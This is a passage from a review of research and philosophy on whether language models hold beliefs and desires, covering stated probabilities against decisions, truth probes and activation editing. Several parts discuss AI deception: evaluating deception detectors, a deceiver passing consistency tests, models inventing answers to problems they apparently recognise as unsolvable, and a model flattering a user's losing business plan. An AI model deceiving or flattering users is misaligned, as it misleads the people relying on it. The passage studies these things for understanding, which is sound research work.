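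On the matched prompts, weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose cut-offs were also closest to the ones in the instructions.

Researchers may be able to find out what a capable model believes by asking it for one probability instead of using 16 prompts. In the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In weak models, the stated probability was a poorer guide to the model's belief, and the belief also predicted action less well. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

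The models' answers also varied with the reasoning they wrote first. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in the answers to a case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. Two conversations with the same model about the same patient can therefore end in different apparent beliefs, which makes it harder to say whether the belief belongs to the model or to the conversation.

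### When a model's words and actions conflict

Other experiments have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how confident they were about future events and then had them bet on those events at prediction-market odds. They first checked that the models could do the task by offering a bet on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. All but one of the models bet on the right side every time.

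On real events, no model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated confidence in a majority of cases. The bets were not random, however, because the models mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution.

One possible explanation is that the models bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely and ignored the price. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event even though it thinks the event will probably happen. A coin toss wouldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side is more likely. If the models made this mistake, their bets could depend on the same belief as their stated confidence, and they would just have been bad at betting. But someone who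 wants to predict the bets would still need to know about the mistake.

Pal and colleagues also found inconsistencies in tasks without odds. They asked models trivia questions and gave them a search tool to use only if unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but a few searched almost as often when their confidence was high. In another experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were moderately more likely to stand by answers they had been confident in, and GPT-4o did this more consistently than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

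*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative, but their decisions did not reflect it, and they kept answering when they should have abstained. They would have lost far less by abstaining when their stated confidence was low.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, 2026) tests for the opposite failure, in which a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one group. If heart disease is in fact more common in that group, the model used information about those patients that it left out of its 30% estimate.

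The study tested four models on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information about who had the condition that the stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The models' decisions mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose. This relation was clear in nine combinations and reversed in one, which involved Llama.

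These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's set includes models released in 2026. Pal and colleagues also used a stricter test, counting a bet as inconsistent if it didn't match the stated probability taken at face value. Smolin and Wilder allow a model to be consistently cautious or to state probabilities on a distorted scale, as long as one number still predicts what it does. Newer models may still fail the stricter test. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models whose confidence matched how often they were right were hardly more consistent than the others.

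### Whether the probabilities fit together

A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. If a model gives smokers a 30% chance of a disease and non-smokers 10%, and expects half of all patients to smoke, it should give 20% for a patient whose habits it doesn't know. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically broke this rule much more badly than a simple statistical model fitted to the real data. Models that did well on their decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* also reports widespread failures of this kind, and finds that combining a model's estimates for subgroups gives a better answer than asking it about the whole population. The models had relevant information about the subgroups but did not reliably use it in the overall estimate.

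*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. But a model can read its earlier answers in that conversation and choose later numbers to fit them, even without a stable belief. Agreement between separate conversations is therefore better evidence that it has one.

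A model's answers can also shift when it rereads its earlier ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view, and their answer probabilities drifted early on. The models had learned nothing new about the question, so a coherent believer would have had no reason to shift in one direction rather than another.

Other researchers have tested how models change their probabilities in response to evidence. Bayes' theorem determines how much evidence should change a belief. If a disease has a 20% chance and a symptom is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the symptom raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced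 updates close to what the theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some respects, so reasoning perfectly from it leads to worse answers.

This finding makes it risky to treat every departure from Bayes' theorem as evidence that a model has no beliefs. A forecaster who knows that her method underestimates storms is right to raise its estimates, even if the method itself can't justify the correction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, even without post-training, so capability seems to matter too.

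Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves, respond to framing and break the rules of probability, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. This is a fair reply to someone who demands perfect coherence, but it doesn't help with a model whose answers are so inconsistent that no belief predicts them, as happened with some of the small models. For an interpretationist, the practical question is how incoherent a model can be before ascribing beliefs to it stops being useful, and the answer will differ between models and subjects.

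### Role play and changes of context

In all these tests, the user asks a straightforward question, but in ordinary use people tell models to play characters, give them false information and set up elaborate scenarios. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this makes it hard to say what a model believes. They wanted clear examples of models deceiving people, and to identify one they had to know that the model believed one thing while trying to make someone believe another.

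Researchers often get examples of apparent deception by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or has taken the prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character. They also report that a prompt sometimes appears to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts what the model said in another conversation might be honest.

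Smolin and Wilder's method could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could repeat all 16 prompts with an added line telling the model to play a doctor who suspects kidney disease in every patient. If the line raised z, the likelihood answers and the decisions would both shift, as they would if the model's belief had changed. If it only lowered the cut-offs, the model would screen more patients while giving the same probabilities, as a cautious doctor might. If it changed the stated probability but not the decisions, that probability would look more like part of the role than a report of the model's belief.

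This test cannot distinguish a model that has a belief from one that role-plays having it well enough. A model that played the doctor thoroughly would raise its probabilities, accept the bets and recommend screening, and z would predict all of it. An interpretationist might accept that the doctor in the role play has the belief. Determining whether the model itself has it requires other evidence, perhaps from what happens when the role play stops.

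Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation in ways that would matter to an agent with the supposed beliefs and goals. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation looks better. Similarly, researchers who think a model is trying to mislead a user can change what the user knows and see whether the model changes its approach.

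### Predicting from desires

Most of Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts gave the model a goal, such as winning points or avoiding missed diagnoses. Only the prompt that just asked whether to screen the patient gave no goal. The cut-off on that prompt shows roughly how the model weighs a missed case against an unnecessary test. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a desire of the model's own.

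Yamin and colleagues prevent an interpreter from explaining every failed prediction with a new desire. They require the value of an action to depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease, not on other details of the profile. An observer can still say that a model dislikes missing sick patients, but can't explain an odd diagnosis by saying that the model wanted to diagnose a 62-year-old with that particular heart trace. The restriction rules out some desires a model could have, but it makes it possible for predictions to fail.

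Smolin and Wilder take their definition of interpretationism from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) is about desires. Several desires may predict the same actions, as in Frankish's chat game. For example, wanting to help, wanting to please and wanting to sound like a helpful assistant all lead to a polite and accurate answer about kidney disease.

When a user proudly shares a business plan that will lose all his savings, a model that wanted to help him would point out the flaw, while one that wanted to please him would praise the plan. Observers could collect many such cases to see which desire better predicts what the model does, but neither desire is guaranteed to predict better than the other. A model might criticise business plans but praise poems, and saying that it wants to help with money and to please about art comes close to just listing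 what it does.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices were largely consistent with one another, and more so in larger models. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would be inconsistent, because no ranking fits all three choices. When the choices are consistent, an observer can assign each outcome a number for how much the model favours it and use the numbers to predict choices between pairs the model hasn't been given.

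Such a ranking predicts what the model will choose when asked, which may not be what it pursues when it has a task and tools. In Pal and colleagues' study, models placed bets that agreed with each other but conflicted with what the models had said. A model's preferences could likewise be consistent within one kind of test and conflict with those it shows in another. A ranking would be better evidence of desire if it predicted behaviour such as which of two jobs an agent neglects when it has time for only one. It would also have to stay the same when the order of the options is swapped and when the model is allowed to say that it has no preference.

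Agents that pursue a goal over time provide better evidence of action. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss Smallville, a simulated town of agents built on GPT-3.5. Software stored each resident's observations and plans as text and fed the important ones back to the model. One resident was described as wanting to plan a Valentine's Day party. She met every other resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and their suggestions shaped the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that her many conversations would be hard to make sense of without mentioning the party.

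The desire predicts her behaviour, but a developer wrote it into her description. If the developer had written "mayoral campaign" instead, an observer would presumably have ascribed a different desire and predicted different conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that sentences like the one in her description, given their role in the software, are the best candidates for the agent's desires. An observer can read them to check what a Smallville resident wants, but can't learn from them whether the underlying model wants anything when no one has written it down.

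Some philosophers would deny that she wants the party, no matter how well the desire predicts her behaviour. On the hedonic theory of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe but don't favour, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, and a record of invitations couldn't establish that she has this disposition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could conceivably act out of duty without any pleasure and still want to do what they did.

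### What a successful prediction leaves open

A representationalist can accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results and still ask what produced them. An observer calculates z from a model's answers, and z could predict those answers well even if nothing in the activations corresponded to it. Some researchers define belief in a way that avoids this question. *BASIL* (2025), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, defines a model's "belief" as the probability it states and does not assume that this matches an internal state.

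If one of two doctors who trained at the same hospital says that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease, we can predict fairly well whether the other would screen him, even if they have never discussed him. Both have read the same notes and learned to weigh them similarly, but no single belief produced both answers. Likewise, a model that reads the same profile afresh for each prompt could give answers that fit together because the profile is the same. A useful control would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. If this worked almost as well as using the model's own probabilities, much of the success would be due to the patient profiles.

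The experiment with reasoning text goes somewhat further. The patient's profile stayed the same throughout, but answers that followed the same reasoning resembled each other more than answers that followed different reasoning. The answers therefore depended on the text of the reasoning, which anyone can read, as well as on the patient. Most of the main prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model might write down a rough probability and then compare it with the threshold. In that case, the state that guided its decision would be partly in the text. To find out whether a pattern of activations also plays this role, researchers would have to look for one and change it.

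Even so, the behavioural results help with that search. Someone looking for a model's belief that a patient is ill now knows that it should move stated probabilities, screening decisions and bets together, by the amounts the fitted slopes predict. A pattern that changed only the word "likely" in one kind of answer would not be that belief.

Yamin and colleagues are similarly cautious about reports of belief. If a model's stated probabilities pass their tests, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent who actually holds them. They say this is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, since a clever enough deceiver could also pass. For an interpretationist, the deceiver stops being a problem once it behaves differently in some other case, but a representationalist holds that it has a different belief even before then.

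### The charge that interpretationism ascribes too much

Others object that successful prediction isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs and desires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism gives coherent accounts of what AI systems do but ascribes mental states they don't have. It would let us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knew how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey the flat for dust. These descriptions may help us predict the machine, but DeVita thinks they are false. Words such as "believe" normally refer to the psychology of living things, so applying them to a model suggests that it has a similar psychology.

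A version of this objection applies to Smolin and Wilder's test. A hospital might have a simple calculator that turns a patient's age, weight and medical history into a probability of kidney disease. If its software compared that probability with each threshold, its answers to all the medical prompts would be perfectly consistent, and z would predict its decisions better than it predicts any language model's. But few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill.

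Dennett answers such cases by counting a system as a believer only if ascribing beliefs explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or a designed device. This excludes the calculator, because anyone who knows its formula can predict it without mentioning beliefs. But it also oddly implies that a model might lose its beliefs if researchers learned to predict it from its mechanism. An interpretationist could instead exclude the calculator for its narrow range. It can do nothing with a Werewolf transcript, whereas the same cut-offs and slopes fit a capable model's decisions about medicine, Werewolf games and surveys.

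Chalmers proposes a compromise called quasi-interpretivism. On this view, a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret it as believing something. A quasi-belief may or may not be a genuine belief, and it does not imply consciousness. DeVita objects that such explanations use the words of psychology without its substance and may miss states peculiar to AI systems. But the term is deliberately neutral about the system's internal states, so researchers can start with quasi-beliefs and then investigate what produces them.

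DeVita would rather drop the psychological words and describe how a system gets from a query, through its stored information, to an output. A "B-state", in which the output comes with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1, replaces belief. Smolin and Wilder's z would fit that description almost as well as it fits "degree of belief", and their predictions would be equally accurate under either name. But the name affects what else people expect. A patient who hears that a model *believes* he is healthy may assume that it would be surprised to learn otherwise, or that it will still think so tomorrow, and none of the 16 prompts tested either assumption.

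## Whether belief-like states can be found in activations

An observer can calculate Smolin and Wilder's number z from a model's answers alone. To find out whether the model computes anything similar, researchers search its activations. Most start with beliefs simpler than one about a patient's chance of kidney disease, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because they need to know the right answers.

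### Training a probe on true and false sentences

Researchers give a model a large set of short sentences, some true and some false, and save its activations at the end of each one. They then train a probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only these vectors, without the text. A typical probe takes a vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further h lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

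If the probe also works on new sentences, researchers test whether the model uses this information. They move the model's vectors along w until the probe classifies a true sentence as false, and check whether the model's answers change.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Their data contained no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added some in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the probes failed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

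Some of these probes scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps they had learned to detect whether a sentence mentions two things that usually go together. "Paris" and "capital of France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so such a probe would classify both versions as true.

Researchers can easily add negations to the data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. They can only train a probe on claims whose truth they know, and nearly all such claims are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could detect either of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Disputed claims, such as the claim that most people benefit from multivitamins, can be true without having the other two properties. A model's opinion would be most interesting on these claims, but nobody can supply the right labels for them.

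### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and adjust the activations so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

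(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises outputs that don't clearly favour one answer. Always outputting 0.5 gives a total loss of 0.25. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

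The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, and its value stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped. Suppose the question is "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and the text also features a tourist who is sure that it is. A probe that detects what the model takes to be true might give 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", while a probe that detects what the tourist would say might give the reverse. Both score 0.05. On questions where the tourist is right, the two probes give the same numbers and so get the same score. If the activations encode the tourist's opinions as sharply as they encode the facts, the formula does not favour a probe for the facts over a probe for the opinions.

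Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, satisfy the consistency condition. They also ran experiments in which the method found some other prominent feature of the text instead of what the model knew. They expect later methods that don't use labels to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

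For plain questions, truth may usually be the most prominent feature in a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports that researchers can often find it there without much data. But to check that they have found truth in a new kind of text, researchers need some questions whose answers they already know, which the paper's method was meant to make unnecessary. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method's probes, too, were unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

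There is better evidence that models can represent the right answer while writing something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Some representations of the right answer persisted in those contexts. So the state that represents Canberra as the capital could persist while the model plays the tourist, although the experiment doesn't show that it does so in every role play.

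### Two directions for truth

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simple probe. They averaged the activations for true sentences and for false ones separately, and took the difference as the direction of truth. In sufficiently large models, true and false sentences separated clearly. But the best direction for plain sentences about cities was not the best one for negated sentences about the same cities.

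Later work by Bürger and colleagues offers an explanation. They found one direction that separates true from false sentences in general and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation, according to Friedman and Duede (2026) in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. A small example with made-up numbers shows how this could have misled the earlier probes. Each sentence has a position along each direction, and a probe trained only on sentences without negation will use both positions, here with a weight of 1 for the general direction and 1.2 for the other.

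| Sentence | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1.2 | 2.44 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1 | −1.2 | −2.44 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 1 | −1.2 | −0.44 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1.2 | 0.44 |

The probe classifies a sentence as true if its score is positive, so it gets both plain sentences right and both negated ones wrong. If researchers train it on all four kinds of sentence, the direction that depends on negation cancels out, and the probe uses only the general one. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction also works for new statements and for subjects outside the training data.

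Some apparent probe failures may reflect errors in the models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37–71% of answers were the same as without the "not", for example "Madrid". When models answered correctly, certain components had suppressed "Madrid" while promoting another favoured city, such as Paris. A probe that gave inconsistent readings of such a model might be accurate, so researchers can attribute the inconsistency to the probe only if they have checked that the model handles the sentences well.

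### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state in a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look for an internal state because a model's behaviour is limited evidence, while researchers can examine and edit everything inside the model. They don't claim that every account of belief requires such a state.

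A state meets the standard of accuracy if it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well, which a state that was usually wrong could not do. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy because it is much easier to test than whether beliefs are reasonable given the training text, though a model trained on lies could believe them all and still meet that weaker standard. Probes now meet the accuracy standard for simple facts, but it excludes few alternatives, as the multivitamin case shows. Many probes also must classify every sentence as true or false, although a model may have no view on whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, find three flawed assumptions in existing methods and propose a probe with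 more than two categories.

Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If a probe indicates that the model believes Paris is in France and believes Proust was French, it should also indicate belief in the two claims joined by "and", in either order. It should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing where the cup is. Friedman and Duede think newer work has overcome many of the early failures, and the general direction of truth is a clear improvement on Azaria and Mitchell's probes. But coherence alone can't identify a belief, because the tourist's opinions may be coherent too.

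Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across all subjects, including cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark's results counted against it, but Bürger and colleagues' general direction counts in its favour. Of the standards, uniformity has the least to do with belief itself. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. Better tools could make these separate representations easy to read, and they would then meet the standard.

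Use is the most important of the four criteria for a representationalist. It requires the model to rely on the state in deciding what to write, as a believer would. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a prompt that says it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit the state so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false instead of true, the model should choose the newspaper.

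Marks and Tegmark ran a narrower test. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, moved its activations along the direction of truth and found that its answers changed. They measured the effect only on the words "true" and "false", so the state they edited might help produce those answers without affecting anything else, such as the model's recommendations about umbrellas. It is also hard to predict what else should change, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. A liar benefits from true beliefs just as an honest speaker does, but uses them to say different things.

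### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants to record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes as they arise, not only its attitudes toward sentences that a researcher supplies. He calls this thought logging. It is one of the central challenges of what he calls propositional interpretability, the project of explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes. If a model were booking travel for a user, the log might show the goal that the user arrive by noon, then the belief that the early train is full, then a 70% probability that the next one will be late.

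In a log of a model's attitudes, a truth probe could help with at most one kind of entry, belief. The probe may indicate whether the model takes "the early train is full" to be true, but it won't show whether the model is considering the train at all, and it doesn't measure goals. A log would also show how long each attitude lasted, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at one moment and leave open how stable its beliefs must be over time.

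The closest thing to such a log so far comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. They measured how a small change to the activations in a given layer changes those in the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a grid of numbers J for each layer. For a vector h, the lens computes

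lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where "norm" rescales the vector, W is the grid that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model is ready to mention in many contexts, not only the word it is about to write. Up to about 25 such concepts are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

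When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation vector and left the rest of it unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the number, and that the swap doesn't work just because the vector for "spider" contains some "8".

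The researchers also compared the lens with an ordinary probe. For 90 questions, they found a direction for the hidden concept by averaging activations, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth, and split it into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The lens part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens part. Most of what this probe found therefore did little to produce the answer, and the same could be true of any probe that researchers have tested only for accuracy.

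### One state with several uses

A single swap can affect many kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Swaps failed most often where the lens had detected little of the original concept.

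This is much closer to how a model would have to use a belief than a change in the word "true" is. But when "France" is replaced with "China", the model answers as if the question had been about China. Whatever it believes about the two countries stays the same, so it doesn't come to believe that Beijing is the capital of France. To change the belief, researchers would have to keep "France" and change which city the model treats as its capital. The spider case is more like changing a belief, because the model has to judge which animal spins webs, and the swap changes that judgement.

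The lens also finds concepts that aren't part of any belief. When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" appeared in the lens's output as the model wrote "crookedly". Telling the model to ignore a concept also made it appear in some trials, though less often. The output is a list of words, so it doesn't show whether the model believes there is an orange or has only been asked to imagine one, or how the words combine into a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The lens could supply some of the content for Chalmers's log, but it can't yet identify the model's attitudes to that content.

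In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and changed "Spanish" to "French" in the activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected when a sentence in the passage was in French.

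It is hard to say what the model believed about the language after the swap. Its answers suggest it believed the passage was French, but its writing shows that it still had the information that the passage was Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between thoughts that people can report and skills they use without thinking. Anthropic says that when its researchers blocked these representations altogether, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". For a representationalist, this suggests that a model can have a state that plays much of the role of a belief while other parts of the model function without using it. A dispositionalist would probably call this an in-between case of belief.

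### Knowing that a problem has no solution

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model knows from what it says. They used 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that had no solution because information was missing or contradictory. When one altered problem asked how many licence plates have two different letters but also required the two letters to be the same, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

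For each of seven models, the researchers trained one probe to detect whether a problem was solvable, which they called knowledge, and another to detect whether the model's reasoning text treated it as solvable, which they called verbalization. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalization probe indicated that the model was treating it as solvable. The two probes used different directions in all seven models. When the researchers told a model that the problem was probably unsolvable, the verbalization reading often changed while the knowledge reading stayed the same. In Gemma 4 31B, this happened in 55% of cases, and the opposite happened in only 8%.

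These results suggest that models sometimes recognise an impossible problem and invent an answer anyway. But Xiros and colleagues labelled the problems for the knowledge probe by whether they were solvable, as a stand-in for whether the model knew this, so the probe may have learned to detect some trace that the alterations left in the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked an unsolvable problem above a solvable one only 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its output on the licence plates is weak evidence. The verbalization probe's task was easier, because by the end of an answer the activations also carry information about what the model has already written.

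The researchers therefore tried changing the activations. In Qwen3 4B, pushing them along either direction made the model decline more problems, including many it could have solved. At high strengths, it declined roughly 60–80% of the solvable problems with the verbalization direction or both directions together, compared with about 1% normally. When they pushed only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, the model declined more of the impossible problems and few of the others. This selective method also worked in a larger Qwen model.

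In Gemma and Llama, the same treatment moved the activations as intended but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the study therefore found something belief-like in the two Qwen models but only readable information in the other two. The changes in Gemma's probe readings look as strong as any in the study, so probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

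### The argument that interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods of this kind are too fragile to establish what a model believes. They point out that the results of probing depend on which concepts researchers look for. In the Othello study, probes for black and white pieces gave very different results from probes for "my pieces" and "your pieces". Similarly, researchers who probed for truth might have found what experts widely accept if they had looked for that instead.

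Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. An engineer designing a footbridge may accept that a crowd will fill it every day, because designing for too few people could kill someone. If a friend asks whether to open a café beside it, she will say that hardly anyone will come, because she assumes the crowd only for the design. What someone accepts changes with what is at stake, whereas what they believe should change with the evidence and otherwise stay much the same across situations.

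A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to some degree, since it could be accurate, fit with other states, cover many subjects and guide what the model writes. To tell it apart from belief, researchers have to change the stakes and the evidence one at a time. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study models' behaviour in a wide range of conversations, varying the prompts, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They cite biologists who had been testing certain electric fish with the kind of signal the fish use to communicate, and who only discovered how the fish filter signals after watching them hunt.

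The example of acceptance is a convincing objection to probes that researchers have tested only on lists of isolated sentences. Behavioural tests can also rival probes. Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful detected its lies well. This method ranked a truthful statement above a lie about 82% of the time, and the best method the company tried, which also relied on asking a model, reached 88%.

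But the argument is a reason to test internal states in more situations, not to look at behaviour first. Researchers could ask a model to plan for a crowd on the footbridge and then to advise on the café, and read and edit the same state each time. If the state changed with the stakes, it would look like acceptance, but if it stayed the same while the model's plans differed, it would look more like a belief that the model was cautious about acting on. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with the Spanish passages, which came out after Friedman and Duede's draft, follows this pattern by giving the model different tasks with the same text.

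Friedman and Duede also suggest that many practical questions about models can be answered without settling whether models have beliefs. They cite a study in which models' stated opinions and choices both shifted during a conversation. A developer can act on that finding whatever caused the shift. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to trust a model in long conversations, and an interpretationist may want nothing more. But the finding doesn't establish whether the opinions depend on an internal state, because a thorough role play could produce the same shift. They accept that work on the internals is worth doing, and disagree mainly about how much of the answer it can provide.

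Hutto and Myin would add that even a state that passed every one of these tests need not have any content.

### The search for desires

Friedman and Duede found few attempts to look for desires inside models. One reason is that researchers have no list of things a model is known to want, which they could use as labels to train a probe. They could use the model's choices as labels instead, as Mazeika and colleagues used choices to rank outcomes. A probe trained this way might detect what the model wants, or only what it is about to choose.

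Researchers have done slightly more work on intentions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" to complete as a couplet. At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

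Friedman and Duede discuss similar evidence collected by the philosopher Iwan Williams. Williams doubts that such plans are intentions like ours, partly because a rhyme that the model hasn't chosen can still influence how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in mind and act in ways that leave it open. Either way, a plan for one line of verse is little evidence of whether a model wants anything for longer than it takes to write the line.

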